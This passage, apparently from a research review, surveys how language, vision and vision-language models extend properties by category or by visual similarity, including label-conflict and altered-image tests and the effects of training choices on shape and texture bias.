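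Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated category from similarity more directly. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", where "daxable" is an invented word. They also asked about things that are similar to a category but outside it. On a measure based on human judgements, bees score 0.92 for similarity to birds and penguins score 0.82, so a model that relied only on similarity would extend the property to bees before penguins.

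The models mostly followed the category. Depending on the model and the similarity measure used to choose the pairs, 79% to 90% of answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the models favoured yes for members of a category even when these were not very similar to it. They seldom favoured yes for non-members, although Llama-3-8B did when the non-members were similar by the human-based measure. The models were still more likely to say yes to similar things, both inside and outside the category.

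Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden representation that determines whether a model treats one thing as a kind of another. They copied that part from, for example, a prompt about birds and robins into a prompt about birds and orchids. If they had found the right part, the answer should change from no to yes. With a balanced mix of pairs chosen by the human-based measure, copying gave the expected answer 80% to 85% of the time. With pairs whose category and similarity disagreed, this fell to 63% to 67%. They conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled.

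The fall was much smaller, about three to five percentage points, when the researchers chose pairs using a similarity measure derived from text. So how entangled the two appear depends on the similarity measure.

### Can a category exist without a name?

It is hard to find out where a model's categories for real animals come from, because nobody knows exactly what the model has read about them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight things with names such as "ruper". They then continued training language models on ordinary text mixed with facts about these things. The eight things formed a family tree in which those on the same branch shared properties and those on the same smaller branch shared more. No sentence named a category, so shared properties were the only sign that two things belonged together.

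One thing also had a property that the researchers withheld from its closest relative. They measured how far this property spread by

log *p*(relative's property | item) − average log *p*(outsiders' properties | item),

where the item is the one from which they withheld the property, and *p* is the probability that the model completes a sentence about the item with the property. A value of 1 means that the model considers the relative's property about 2.7 times as likely as a typical outsider's.

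Properties spread more between close relatives than between distant ones. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared. The representations of the eight things also came to reflect the tree. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a standard clustering method recovered the tree perfectly from them.

As Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, shared properties were enough to form a category without a name. By the same reasoning, a name should carry properties best when the model has learned that things with that name share many properties.

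Models spread properties more by category when they had first trained for longer on ordinary text. Larger models did so less than smaller ones when both received the same number of invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately and so rely less on grouping things, which fits their finding that larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster. The spread by category also faded when the invented facts stopped appearing in the training text, so a model that has learned a category from a few documents may later stop using it.

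### What does learning from pictures add?

Training a language model on pictures might improve its knowledge of categories, such as the fact that crows are birds, or only make it better at using that knowledge. Qin, Varghese and colleagues, in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with the vision-language models built from them. They gave each model a written description of a scene and a question that used a broader word than the description. If the description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether there were any mammals.

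The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the task involved no pictures. When the researchers asked directly whether a cat is a feline or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models' internal organisation of categories was also almost the same before and after training on pictures. Qin and colleagues conclude that this training helps a model use its knowledge of categories but hardly changes the knowledge itself. However, the vision-language models had also received more text, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement.

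Qin and colleagues also tested whether visual similarity could explain the gain, using the vision-language version of Qwen2.5 and questions on which it beat its text-only counterpart. The vision-language model was more accurate when members of the narrower category looked like other members of the broader one (a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.19). For the text-only model, the slope was 0.23 with a standard error of 0.17, which is not significant. The evidence that visual similarity helps the vision-language model more is weak, because the two slopes differ by only slightly more than one standard error if the estimates are independent.

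### The missing triad

Nobody seems to have run the 1986 triads on a vision-language model, at least in the preprints where most such work appears. Dhole (2026) adapted the task into eleven multiple-choice text questions in *BabyReasoningBench* and tested two small language models trained partly on speech to children. Each got seven right. If each question had two options, guessing would produce seven or more correct answers 27% of the time, so this score is very weak evidence that either model can do the task. The questions also leave out the pictures, so they can't test whether a model gives a name more weight than appearance.

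Allen and colleagues' two-category task has the form of a triad, but the model has to name the third object rather than extend a property to it.

That task would be fairly easy to turn into a triad. The prompt could show a flamingo and a bat, give a fact about each one's heart, and then ask about the blackbird. Comparing the model's answers with and without the label "bird" for the blackbird would show how much the word adds to what the model infers from the picture. The 1986 control, in which the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, is harder to interpret with a model. If the model recognises the shark, the label conflicts with the picture, so the answer also depends on which of the two the model relies on.

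## Which wins when a word or prior knowledge contradicts the picture?

A written label can conflict with an animal's appearance, as when someone writes "dog" on a drawing of a cat. A picture can also conflict with what a model has learned about a category. A model shown a photograph of a three-legged dog may recognise the dog but still answer that it has four legs, because most dogs do.

### A wrong name on the picture

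In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Words visible in a web picture often appear in its caption too, so they were probably a useful cue in CLIP's training.

Newer vision-language models can make the same mistake. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a line drawing of a cat that had "DOG" written over it and the instruction "Name the animal you see". Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials, both in English and in Chinese. Grok 4 Fast answered "cat" in 12 of 50 trials in English, but never in Chinese.

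The test used only one drawing, so repeating it 50 times shows how consistent a model is on that drawing but not how it would respond to others. Zheng and colleagues note that the drawing has little visual detail and that a realistic picture might change some models' answers. They don't report testing the drawing without the word, so we don't know how reliably the models recognise the cat. The instruction is also ambiguous, because someone might take the word as the answer the questioner wants. In a milder test, where some pictures of fruit had swapped labels, the labels had a comparatively modest effect.

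A model that answers "dog" when shown a cat may only be repeating the word. Asking whether the animal can retract its claws would show whether the word also leads the model to give the cat a dog's properties.

The wrong word can also be in the question. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 questions that assume something false about a picture, such as "What color is the ball?" for a picture of a surfing dog with no ball. GPT-4o answered as if the assumption were true 57% of the time according to a judge model from the GPT-4o series, and 59% according to Llama-3.3-70B. The first judge's figures for five smaller models ranged from 41% to 84%. These models are now old, and some of the errors may come from a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes.

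### When the animal is an exception

If a model recognises a chicken and answers that it has two legs without counting them, it is generalising by label, because the answer comes entirely from the category it inferred. The answer is usually right, but it is visibly wrong if the chicken in the picture has three legs.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on pictures like this. All five first identified and counted the familiar originals with 100% accuracy. The researchers then had an image generator add a leg to each of 91 animals, and kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear. When asked how many legs the animal had, the models were right for 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals. Their average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, including altered logos, flags and chessboards.

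Later tests found the same problem in a milder form. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored near the maximum on both. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual count. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a fall from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5. The tests used different pictures, so the higher scores don't prove that newer models have improved.

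However, these errors don't prove that the category label is responsible. Apart from the extra leg, a three-legged chicken looks like a two-legged one, so a model that generalised by visual similarity to remembered pictures would also answer "two".

When Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with a four-striped logo, counting accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. Only the word had changed, so this is evidence that the name matters, although an irrelevant word might have lowered accuracy too. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the visual context matters more. Knowledge of familiar categories can't explain all the mistakes, because the models also made them on invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern, often giving the number that would have fitted the surrounding cells.

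### Lions, lionesses and manes

*VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) varied the question as well as the picture. It used 1,601 photographs of real exceptions, such as lionesses (which have no mane) and three-legged cats, and as many pictures of typical members of the same categories. Frank and Allaway tested eleven models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over those models, with lions as the example.

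| Question | Typical picture (lion with a mane) | Exceptional picture (lioness) |
|---|---|---|
| Do lions have manes? | 82% | 39% |
| Does this lion have a mane? | 79% | 71% |
| Do lionesses have manes? | 60% | 73% |

When the question is about lions in general, the right answer is yes whatever the picture shows. But replacing the pictured lion with a lioness cut accuracy by more than half. In this case, the models relied too much on the picture and not enough on what they had learned about lions.

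The question about "this lion" tests for the opposite mistake, which was less common. When the picture showed a lioness, the models correctly answered no 71% of the time. If every answer other than no was a yes, they said that this lion has a mane 29% of the time and that lions have manes 39% of the time, when the correct rates were 0% and 100%. So the models hardly distinguished between a fact about a category and a fact about one member of it.

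Four of the eleven models did better on the exceptions than on typical animals. Frank and Allaway suggest these models may treat the question as a hint that something about the animal is unusual. A simpler explanation is that they answer "no" more readily, since "no" is the right answer for every exception. The same four models did worst when shown a picture of a typical lion and asked whether lions have manes, where the right answer is "yes".

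Using the narrower name made little difference. Accuracy was 74% for "Does this lioness have a mane?" and 71% with "this lion" instead. But even a correct answer may come from the category, since a model can classify the animal as a lioness and answer from what it learned about lionesses, without using the part of the picture where a mane would be. The models may have done so much better here than in Vo and colleagues' test partly because the web has many photographs of lionesses and very few of five-legged dogs.

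### The same evidence as text and as an image

These results might suggest that stored knowledge generally outweighs an image when a model has to choose. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models in a way that produced the opposite result for many of them. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered the same way five times in a row without help. They then gave it a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text, and counted how often all three of its new answers followed the passage. Their measure compares the two rates:

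gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate).

A positive gap means the model gave up its stored answer more often when the passage was an image than when it was text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.86 on one of the two sets of questions, where it followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text. On each set, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap, but most of the gaps were small. GPT-4o had a positive gap on one set and a negative gap on the other, and two older LLaVA models had negative gaps on both.

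Lee and colleagues also gave each model a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the model's stored answer. Reversing the order of the text and image reversed the preferred source for eight of the 13 models on one set of questions and six on the other. InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever came last, with a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when the text came first.

The images in this experiment show printed sentences rather than animals or objects, so we can learn little about visual similarity from the results. They are compatible with the counting results, because a model can read the answer directly from a printed passage but has to find and count a chicken's legs. Together with the drawing of the cat, they suggest that words in an image can strongly influence a model even when it overlooks other visible details.

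### Is the detail missing or only outweighed?

A model that answers "two" for a three-legged bird may be unable to pick out the third leg, or it may represent the leg but give more weight to the fact that birds have two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to find out which by putting worked examples in the prompt. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, they showed the model other animals with the correct number of legs. Such examples might lead a model to use an ability it already has, though a few shouldn't be enough to teach it a new one.

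The tests covered counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial position. With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The examples probably taught the models more than how to format their answers, because formatting alone should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture.

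Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of different ways of reaching it. In the simplest case, the model either recalls the usual number or counts, and

*p*(answer) = *p*(recall) × *p*(answer | recall) + *p*(count) × *p*(answer | count).

Suppose a hypothetical model recalls the usual answer 80% of the time and counts 20% of the time, and its counts are right 70% of the time. It then scores 94% on ordinary animals and 14% on altered ones. If worked examples lead it to count 60% of the time, it scores 82% on ordinary animals and 42% on altered ones. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern in the leg-counting task. It gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, as we would expect if it counted more often but not very reliably.

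Another possible explanation is that a model learned from the worked examples that the usual answer is often wrong, since half of them, where possible, were altered pictures. This would also raise accuracy on altered animals and lower it on ordinary ones. Using only ordinary animals as examples would help to separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models. A vision-language model converts a picture into a series of codes, called image tokens, and uses attention to set how much each one contributes to the answer. They found the words closest in meaning to each token, and some tokens corresponded to "peacock" and others to "leg". When the prompt included worked examples, the models gave less attention to the peacock tokens and more to the leg tokens.

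Attention alone doesn't show what causes an answer, so they also blocked the tokens that pointed to the usual answer, and gave the models no worked examples. In the counting task, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B. In every task, it helped more than blocking the same number of other tokens at random. *CounterCount* similarly concludes that models have the visual evidence but underuse it, and finds that redirecting attention to the relevant part of the picture moves answers towards the correct count.

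So the conflict seems to be settled at least partly when the model combines information from the picture to produce its answer, not only when it first encodes the picture. The blocking experiment also supports the view that recognising the category causes some of the errors. But the experiment can't fully separate the effect of category from that of appearance, because a token whose nearest word is "peacock" may also encode what the peacock looks like.

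Lee and colleagues found that earlier steps, such as image preparation, can also matter. When they prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its gap went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own −34.9. But the shift may have occurred because the new procedure made the printed text harder to read. Preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen2.5-VL does barely affected LLaVA.

Models get some pictures wrong because they have trouble counting. Worked examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with animals that had fewer. Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no category suggests an answer. Worked examples helped for some numbers of shapes and hurt for others.

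### Do instructions and training help?

Telling a model to check the picture has mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues asked models to check that the picture contained what the question mentioned. The rate of answers that accepted a false assumption fell from 48% to 37% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, but rose from 41% to 60% for the 2-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider both text and image. The instruction was meant to balance the two sources, but it made the model far more one-sided when the image came first, with the gap rising from 2 to 71.

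Showing a model the original picture or letting it reason at greater length helps to a limited extent. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 scored 7.8 points higher when it could compare the altered picture with the original. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of the written reasoning to about 40%, then declined as the reasoning got longer.

Further training has larger effects. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on correct answers to questions with false assumptions, which reduced how often it accepted those assumptions from 48% to 32%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers with the same meaning as the correct one reduced this to 20%. With the same methods, an older model, InstructBLIP, lost up to three-quarters of its performance on some other tests. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses rare but real scenes instead of edited pictures,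 and reports that its method reduced answers based on prior expectations in all six models tested.

It is less clear that such training teaches a model to check pictures in general. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the version and the training method. The gains on the other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

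## Which training and design choices shift the balance?

Two networks that generalise differently usually differ in several ways, such as their architecture, training pictures, labels and training recipe. The recipe alone can matter a lot, as it did for how well a ResNet-50 coped without local shape. To show that one choice causes a difference, a researcher has to change only that choice. Some of the studies below do this, while others change two or three things at once.

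### How many examples does it take to create a preference?

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, asked how many named objects a network must see before it extends new names to objects of the same shape. They based their design on an experiment in which 17-month-olds learned four invented names over seven weeks of play. Each name referred to objects of one shape, whatever their colour and material. These toddlers then extended other new names by shape too, but toddlers without the play sessions did not.

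The networks learned names that followed the same rule, with colours and textures shuffled at random. At test, a network received an object whose shape, colour and texture were all new, and three other objects, one matching its shape, one its colour and one its texture. Feinman and Lake took the network's choice to be the object whose internal representation had the highest cosine similarity to the first object's. The test therefore also gives a good idea of how the network would extend a new property from one object to another.

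An untrained network with one hidden layer chose by shape 35% of the time, about what guessing would give. After training on three examples of each of four names, it did so 80% of the time. Its input gave shape, colour and texture as separate lists of zeros and ones. A convolutional network, which had to find the shape in a picture, reached 75% after six examples of each of eight names. When the names followed colour instead, the convolutional network chose by colour 73% of the time after only three examples of each of two names.

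Training on a few dozen pictures can create a preference for shape, and even fewer can create one for colour. But these networks learned from data in which only one cue predicted the name, so the results don't show which cue a network would rely on if several predicted it. The networks' preference before training also depended on how the pictures were made. Untrained networks favoured shape when the texture was drawn onto the object, so Feinman and Lake stored texture separately from colour.

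### What happens when children and a network get the same lessons?

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a ResNet-18. Each category depended on size, shape or surface pattern. The learner saw six pairs of pictures, and one, three or all six pairs came with a label, such as "these are both modis" or "only this is a modi".

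The researchers also varied how well the pictures in a pair matched. In the well-matched version, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that defined the category, and two modis shared that feature but differed in colour. In the poorly matched version, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways too, and two modis also had the same colour. The table shows the scores for categories defined by shape.

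| Labelled pairs | Children, well matched | Network, well matched | Children, poorly matched | Network, poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 69% | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 96% | 80% | 90% | 60% |

With well-matched pairs, the network started near chance (50%) and improved with every increase in labels, while the children needed only one label. The extra labels did not help the network when the pairs were poorly matched. One likely reason is that two modis in a poorly matched pair shared a colour as well as a shape, so the label supported a colour rule equally well.

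The network scored at least 90% on size in every condition, so it wasn't slow to learn in general. The children, by contrast, scored between 48% and 62% on size when the pairs were poorly matched.

The comparison between the network's conditions is fairly well controlled, because Qiu and Leong kept the architecture and training settings the same and averaged over 20 random seeds. The comparison with children is less well controlled. The children had years of experience looking at objects, and for unlabelled pairs they heard only "Look at these!", whereas the network received information about whether the two pictures belonged to the same category. The children were also scored only on how many of the six modis they picked, so a child who picked every picture would get full marks, while the network lost marks for accepting non-modis.

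### Do broad names work better than narrow ones?

Researchers can also change the labels and leave the pictures alone, which is the closest that image-only studies come to separating label from looks.

In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained networks with the same convolutional architecture on photographs of 30 kinds of thing, such as dogs and bananas, which fall into ten broader categories, such as mammals and fruit. The networks learned the narrow names, the broad names, or one set followed by the other, in either order. To test each network, the researchers averaged its representations of the training pictures in each category, then assigned each new picture to the category whose average had the highest cosine similarity to the new picture's representation.

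| Names used in training | Broad category correct | Narrow category correct |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 85% | 80% |
| Broad only | 89% | 66% |
| Narrow, then broad | 91% | 78% |
| Broad, then narrow | 90% | 81% |

Training only on broad labels raised accuracy on broad categories by 4 points but lowered it on narrow ones by 14. Neural collapse would have this effect, because it pulls together the representations of everything labelled "fruit". Training on the narrow labels afterwards restored the lost accuracy.

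Ahn and colleagues also shifted, rotated, blurred and brightened the test images and added noise. All the networks performed much worse, but the one that learned broad labels first and narrow ones second held up best, especially against noise and blur. However, it had two rounds of training, while the networks trained on one kind of label had only one. The network trained in the opposite order is a better comparison, but it finished on a different task, so the two differ in more than label order.

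In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied the number of classes much further. They took a trained network's codes for the ImageNet pictures and found the directions in which the codes varied most. Splitting the pictures at the median along one direction gives two classes, and splitting them along *n* directions gives 2ⁿ. They then trained networks from scratch on between 2 and 64 of these classes, and compared them with networks that had the same architecture, pictures and training recipe but learned ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

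Networks trained on only eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than those trained on 1,000. The test compared how networks and people ranked the similarity of pairs drawn from 1,854 kinds of object. The eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of the objects. The advantage held for a ResNet-50, a newer convolutional design and a vision transformer, and even when the eight-class network was trained on only about 1% of the pictures.

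However, the best eight classes came from CLIP's codes, so some of what CLIP had learned passed into the new networks through the labels. To check this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these also beat the 1,000-class network on human similarity, though it did slightly worse than the network with CLIP's classes. Broad labels alone aren't enough, since a network trained on classes made from raw pixels agreed less with recordings from the visual cortex than an untrained network did.

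By the dot-product formula, a property learned for gorillas should spread further to other animals in a network whose codes group animals more closely, but neither study tested this by teaching its networks a new property. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing it in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*. They labelled each picture at several levels, such as "dog" and "Dalmatian", and reproduced patterns in how people generalise. According to Ahn and colleagues, training on names like "dog" helped networks extend a new category from a few examples of one narrow kind to the whole broader kind.

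### How much does altering the pictures change?

Most training recipes use augmentation, which means randomly altering each picture every time the network sees it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured how augmentation affects shape bias, using the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues.

Networks are usually trained on enlarged random crops of each picture, some as small as 8% of it. A small piece of a cat shows fur but no outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Training on the centre of every picture instead raised shape bias in all four networks tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in a ResNet-50. That network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

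They then added other changes to the ResNet-50's recipe one after another.

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
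| More pictures altered | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

This is the largest controlled effect on shape bias in this section, measured with the same architecture and photographs. The share of conflict images that the network classified by shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the network hadn't only got worse at recognising textures.

The gains on sketches, shown in the last column, didn't track the gains in shape bias. Distorting the colours added 5.7 points on sketches and 6.3 points of shape bias, while the last three steps added less than one point on sketches and 26 points of shape bias. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee better recognition when the style of the pictures changes, and a study that reports only shape bias may overstate how much a recipe helps.

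Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and trained AlexNet and a ResNet-50 to identify either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the preference for texture doesn't come from an inability to learn shape.

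### Does it matter how reliable a cue is early in training?

Blurring pictures raised shape bias in those experiments, and *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that training networks on blurred pictures first improved their later accuracy on ImageNet. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* argues that degrading early pictures may not protect a network from shortcuts, because shortcut learning depends on how reliably a cue predicts the label early in learning, and degradation may leave that reliability unchanged.

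The main experiment lays a texture over small photographs from ten classes. During training, the texture matches the photograph's class with probability *p*. With *K* classes, the information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

*I* = log₂*K* + *p* log₂*p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)].

With ten classes, the texture carries 3.32 bits of information about the class if it always matches the label, 0.74 bits if it matches half the time, and zero if it matches 10% of the time, which is the chance rate. Blurring a picture makes the texture harder to see, but if the network can still tell the textures apart, they still carry 3.32 bits. The blur may even degrade the object more than the texture. Breaking the link between texture and label removes this information while leaving the texture perfectly visible.

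After this early training, the networks trained on pictures where the texture was a highly reliable guide to the object. The table shows how often they named the object correctly when object and texture conflicted, averaged over a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

| Early training | Before further training | After one pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture matches 10% of the time | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
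| Texture matches 75% of the time | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Texture always matches, degraded pictures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Texture always matches, clear pictures | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column supports the distinction between degrading a picture and breaking the link. The other columns limit the claim about early training. One pass with a reliable texture removed most of the benefit, and 48 passes removed all of it. The benefit lasted longer in an experiment with handwritten digits. After one pass of further training, a small convolutional network that started with a texture matching 25% of the time still classified 63.3% of conflict pictures correctly, compared with 3.2% when the texture had always matched.

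Another experiment froze seven kinds of image representations and trained only a new output layer on each. Accuracy on conflict images fell from 56.9% when texture matched the label in 10% of training images to 11.4% when it always matched. Retraining the last layer can reduce a network's reliance on a misleading cue, but here it increased it. The result is good evidence that a cue's reliability matters, but it can't show that the early stages of training matter most, because the new layer was trained in only one stage.

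So there is stronger evidence that a network's choice of cue depends on how reliable the cue was in its most recent training than that its early experience has a lasting effect. The studies of blur don't contradict this, because Hermann, Chen and Kornblith blurred ordinary photographs, in which texture doesn't predict the label perfectly, and the experiments that began training with blurred pictures measured accuracy on ImageNet, not on conflict images.

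### Does the training objective matter?

A network can also learn without class labels, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained networks on several such tasks, froze the convolutional layers and trained new upper layers to classify ImageNet images. Shape bias in a ResNet-50 ranged from 14.4% to 37.0% depending on the task, compared with 21.9% when the network was trained with labels.

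The highest shape-bias score in the comparison came from SimCLR, which learns to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture. It scored 15 points above training on labels, but the gap probably came from the alterations rather than the learning objective. SimCLR's training distorts colours and blurs pictures, which raises shape bias by itself. In an extra control, a ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, slightly above SimCLR.

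The training objective has some effect of its own. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, training to predict image rotations gave a higher shape bias than training to predict class labels, perhaps because a texture that looks the same at every orientation doesn't help a network predict rotation.

### Are transformers different from convolutional networks?

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across a whole picture, while the attention layers in a transformer use the picture's content to determine how much each position contributes. Published transformers and convolutional networks tend to differ in training data and methods as well as architecture, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether attention makes transformers less dependent on texture, as people often suggest.

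In a cleaner test, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared a ResNet-50 with a version that used attention in place of every convolution, training both with the same settings. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, so attention made little difference and did not increase it. However, the attention covered only a small neighbourhood around each position, so the experiment does not show whether shape bias is affected by the attention in a standard vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture.

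The study of early cue precision also includes both designs, and neither did better in both tests. With simple shapes and a highly reliable texture, a small transformer got 3.8% of conflict pictures right and a small convolutional network 5.6%. With digits whose early texture always matched the label, a small attention network scored 48.0% and a small convolutional one 3.2%. These networks differed in more than one component, so the results don't show that attention caused the large gap.

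Building a network to resemble the brain doesn't reliably help either. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested three networks designed to match the primate visual system and found shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The clearest architectural effect still comes from the comparison of linear and nonlinear networks, where adding ReLU units was enough to produce a bias towards the more available cue.

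### Do captions or prompts help?

CLIP was trained on far more pictures than a standard ResNet-50, and more varied ones, so its advantages over that network don't show that captions help. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared CLIP models trained with and without renditions and showed how much the pictures matter, but all of those models learned from captions. Measuring the effect of captions would require training two copies of a network on the same pictures, one with captions and the other with class names.

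Prompts are easier to study because a researcher can change the wording while keeping the model and the picture the same. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models on conflict images and moved shape bias to as low as 49% or as high as 72% by rewording the prompt. The wording clearly caused the change, but it may have done so by changing the task. A model that names the texture when a prompt draws attention to textures is following instructions, and may behave differently when it has to extend a new property.

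### Can a network learn similarity from people?

If the trouble is that a network's codes put the wrong things close together, one remedy is to train the codes directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with the odd-one-out judgements that Mahner and colleagues also used, treating each as a choice of the most similar pair. The method has four steps:

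1. Take a large trained vision model as the teacher and learn a linear transformation of its codes, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, so that it predicts how people's choices would divide among the three pairs. A penalty keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling, which preserves most of what the teacher knows about fine differences.
2. Give the teacher the ImageNet pictures and sort their new codes into 500 clusters. Then draw ten million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another.
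3. For each set, record the probability that the teacher gives to each pair.
4. Train other models, the students, until their probabilities match the teacher's.

The probability of a pair depends on the dot products *S* between codes:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = exp(*S*ₐb) / [exp(*S*ₐb) + exp(*S*ₐc) + exp(*S*bc)].

Suppose the dot product of a student's codes is 2 for a lizard and a leafy plant, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the plant. The student then pairs the lizard with the plant with probability 0.67 and with the dog with probability 0.24. If the teacher gives these pairs probabilities of 0.10 and 0.85, training moves the lizard's code towards the dog's and away from the plant's. Muttenthaler and colleagues report this kind of change in one classifier, where lizards had been close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

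They then collected new human judgements to test the students. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time (guessing would give 33%). After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. The lowest original score belonged to an image classifier. But when two of the three pictures came from the same class, classifiers did very well, as did models trained to match pictures with text. We would expect this from training on narrow category names.

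The training also improved accuracy under distribution shift. In the BREEDS tests, training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same classes, so a network might learn "bird" from some kinds of bird and be tested on others. The researchers froze each model and fitted a linear layer to its codes, as one would to teach a network a new property. Accuracy rose for every type of model on all four BREEDS tests, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection.

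These results bear more directly on property extension than findings about shape bias do, because a linear layer had to apply a category's name to new kinds of thing in that category. But they don't include a case where category and appearance conflict, as with the blackbird and the bat, and the new kinds of bird may look much like those used in training.

The human judgements' contribution to the gain is also uncertain. Comparing each model with itself before the extra training rules out differences in architecture and original data, but the students also learned from a strong teacher and ten million new sets of pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared one student with a model that lacked the human alignment. Where the two models gave different similarity judgements, every person in the study agreed more often with the aligned one. This links the change in similarity judgements to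 the human data, but not necessarily all of the gain in accuracy.

Human judgements of similarity can reflect category as well as appearance, so a network trained on them may learn both. Tests of such a network therefore need a measure of visual similarity that doesn't rely on the same kind of judgement.

The table sets out how each factor shifts generalisation and how well the evidence isolates it.

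| Factor | Direction of the effect | Strength of evidence | What the studies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of names and examples that follow shape | Towards shape, with as few as 48 pictures | Strong for invented objects | Visual cues |
| More labelled pairs | Better on shape if the pairs are well matched, no gain otherwise | Moderate; one network design | Visual cues |
| Broad instead of narrow labels | Codes closer to human similarity, with some loss of narrow distinctions | Strong for codes, untested for new properties | Closest to label against looks, but without a conflict between them |
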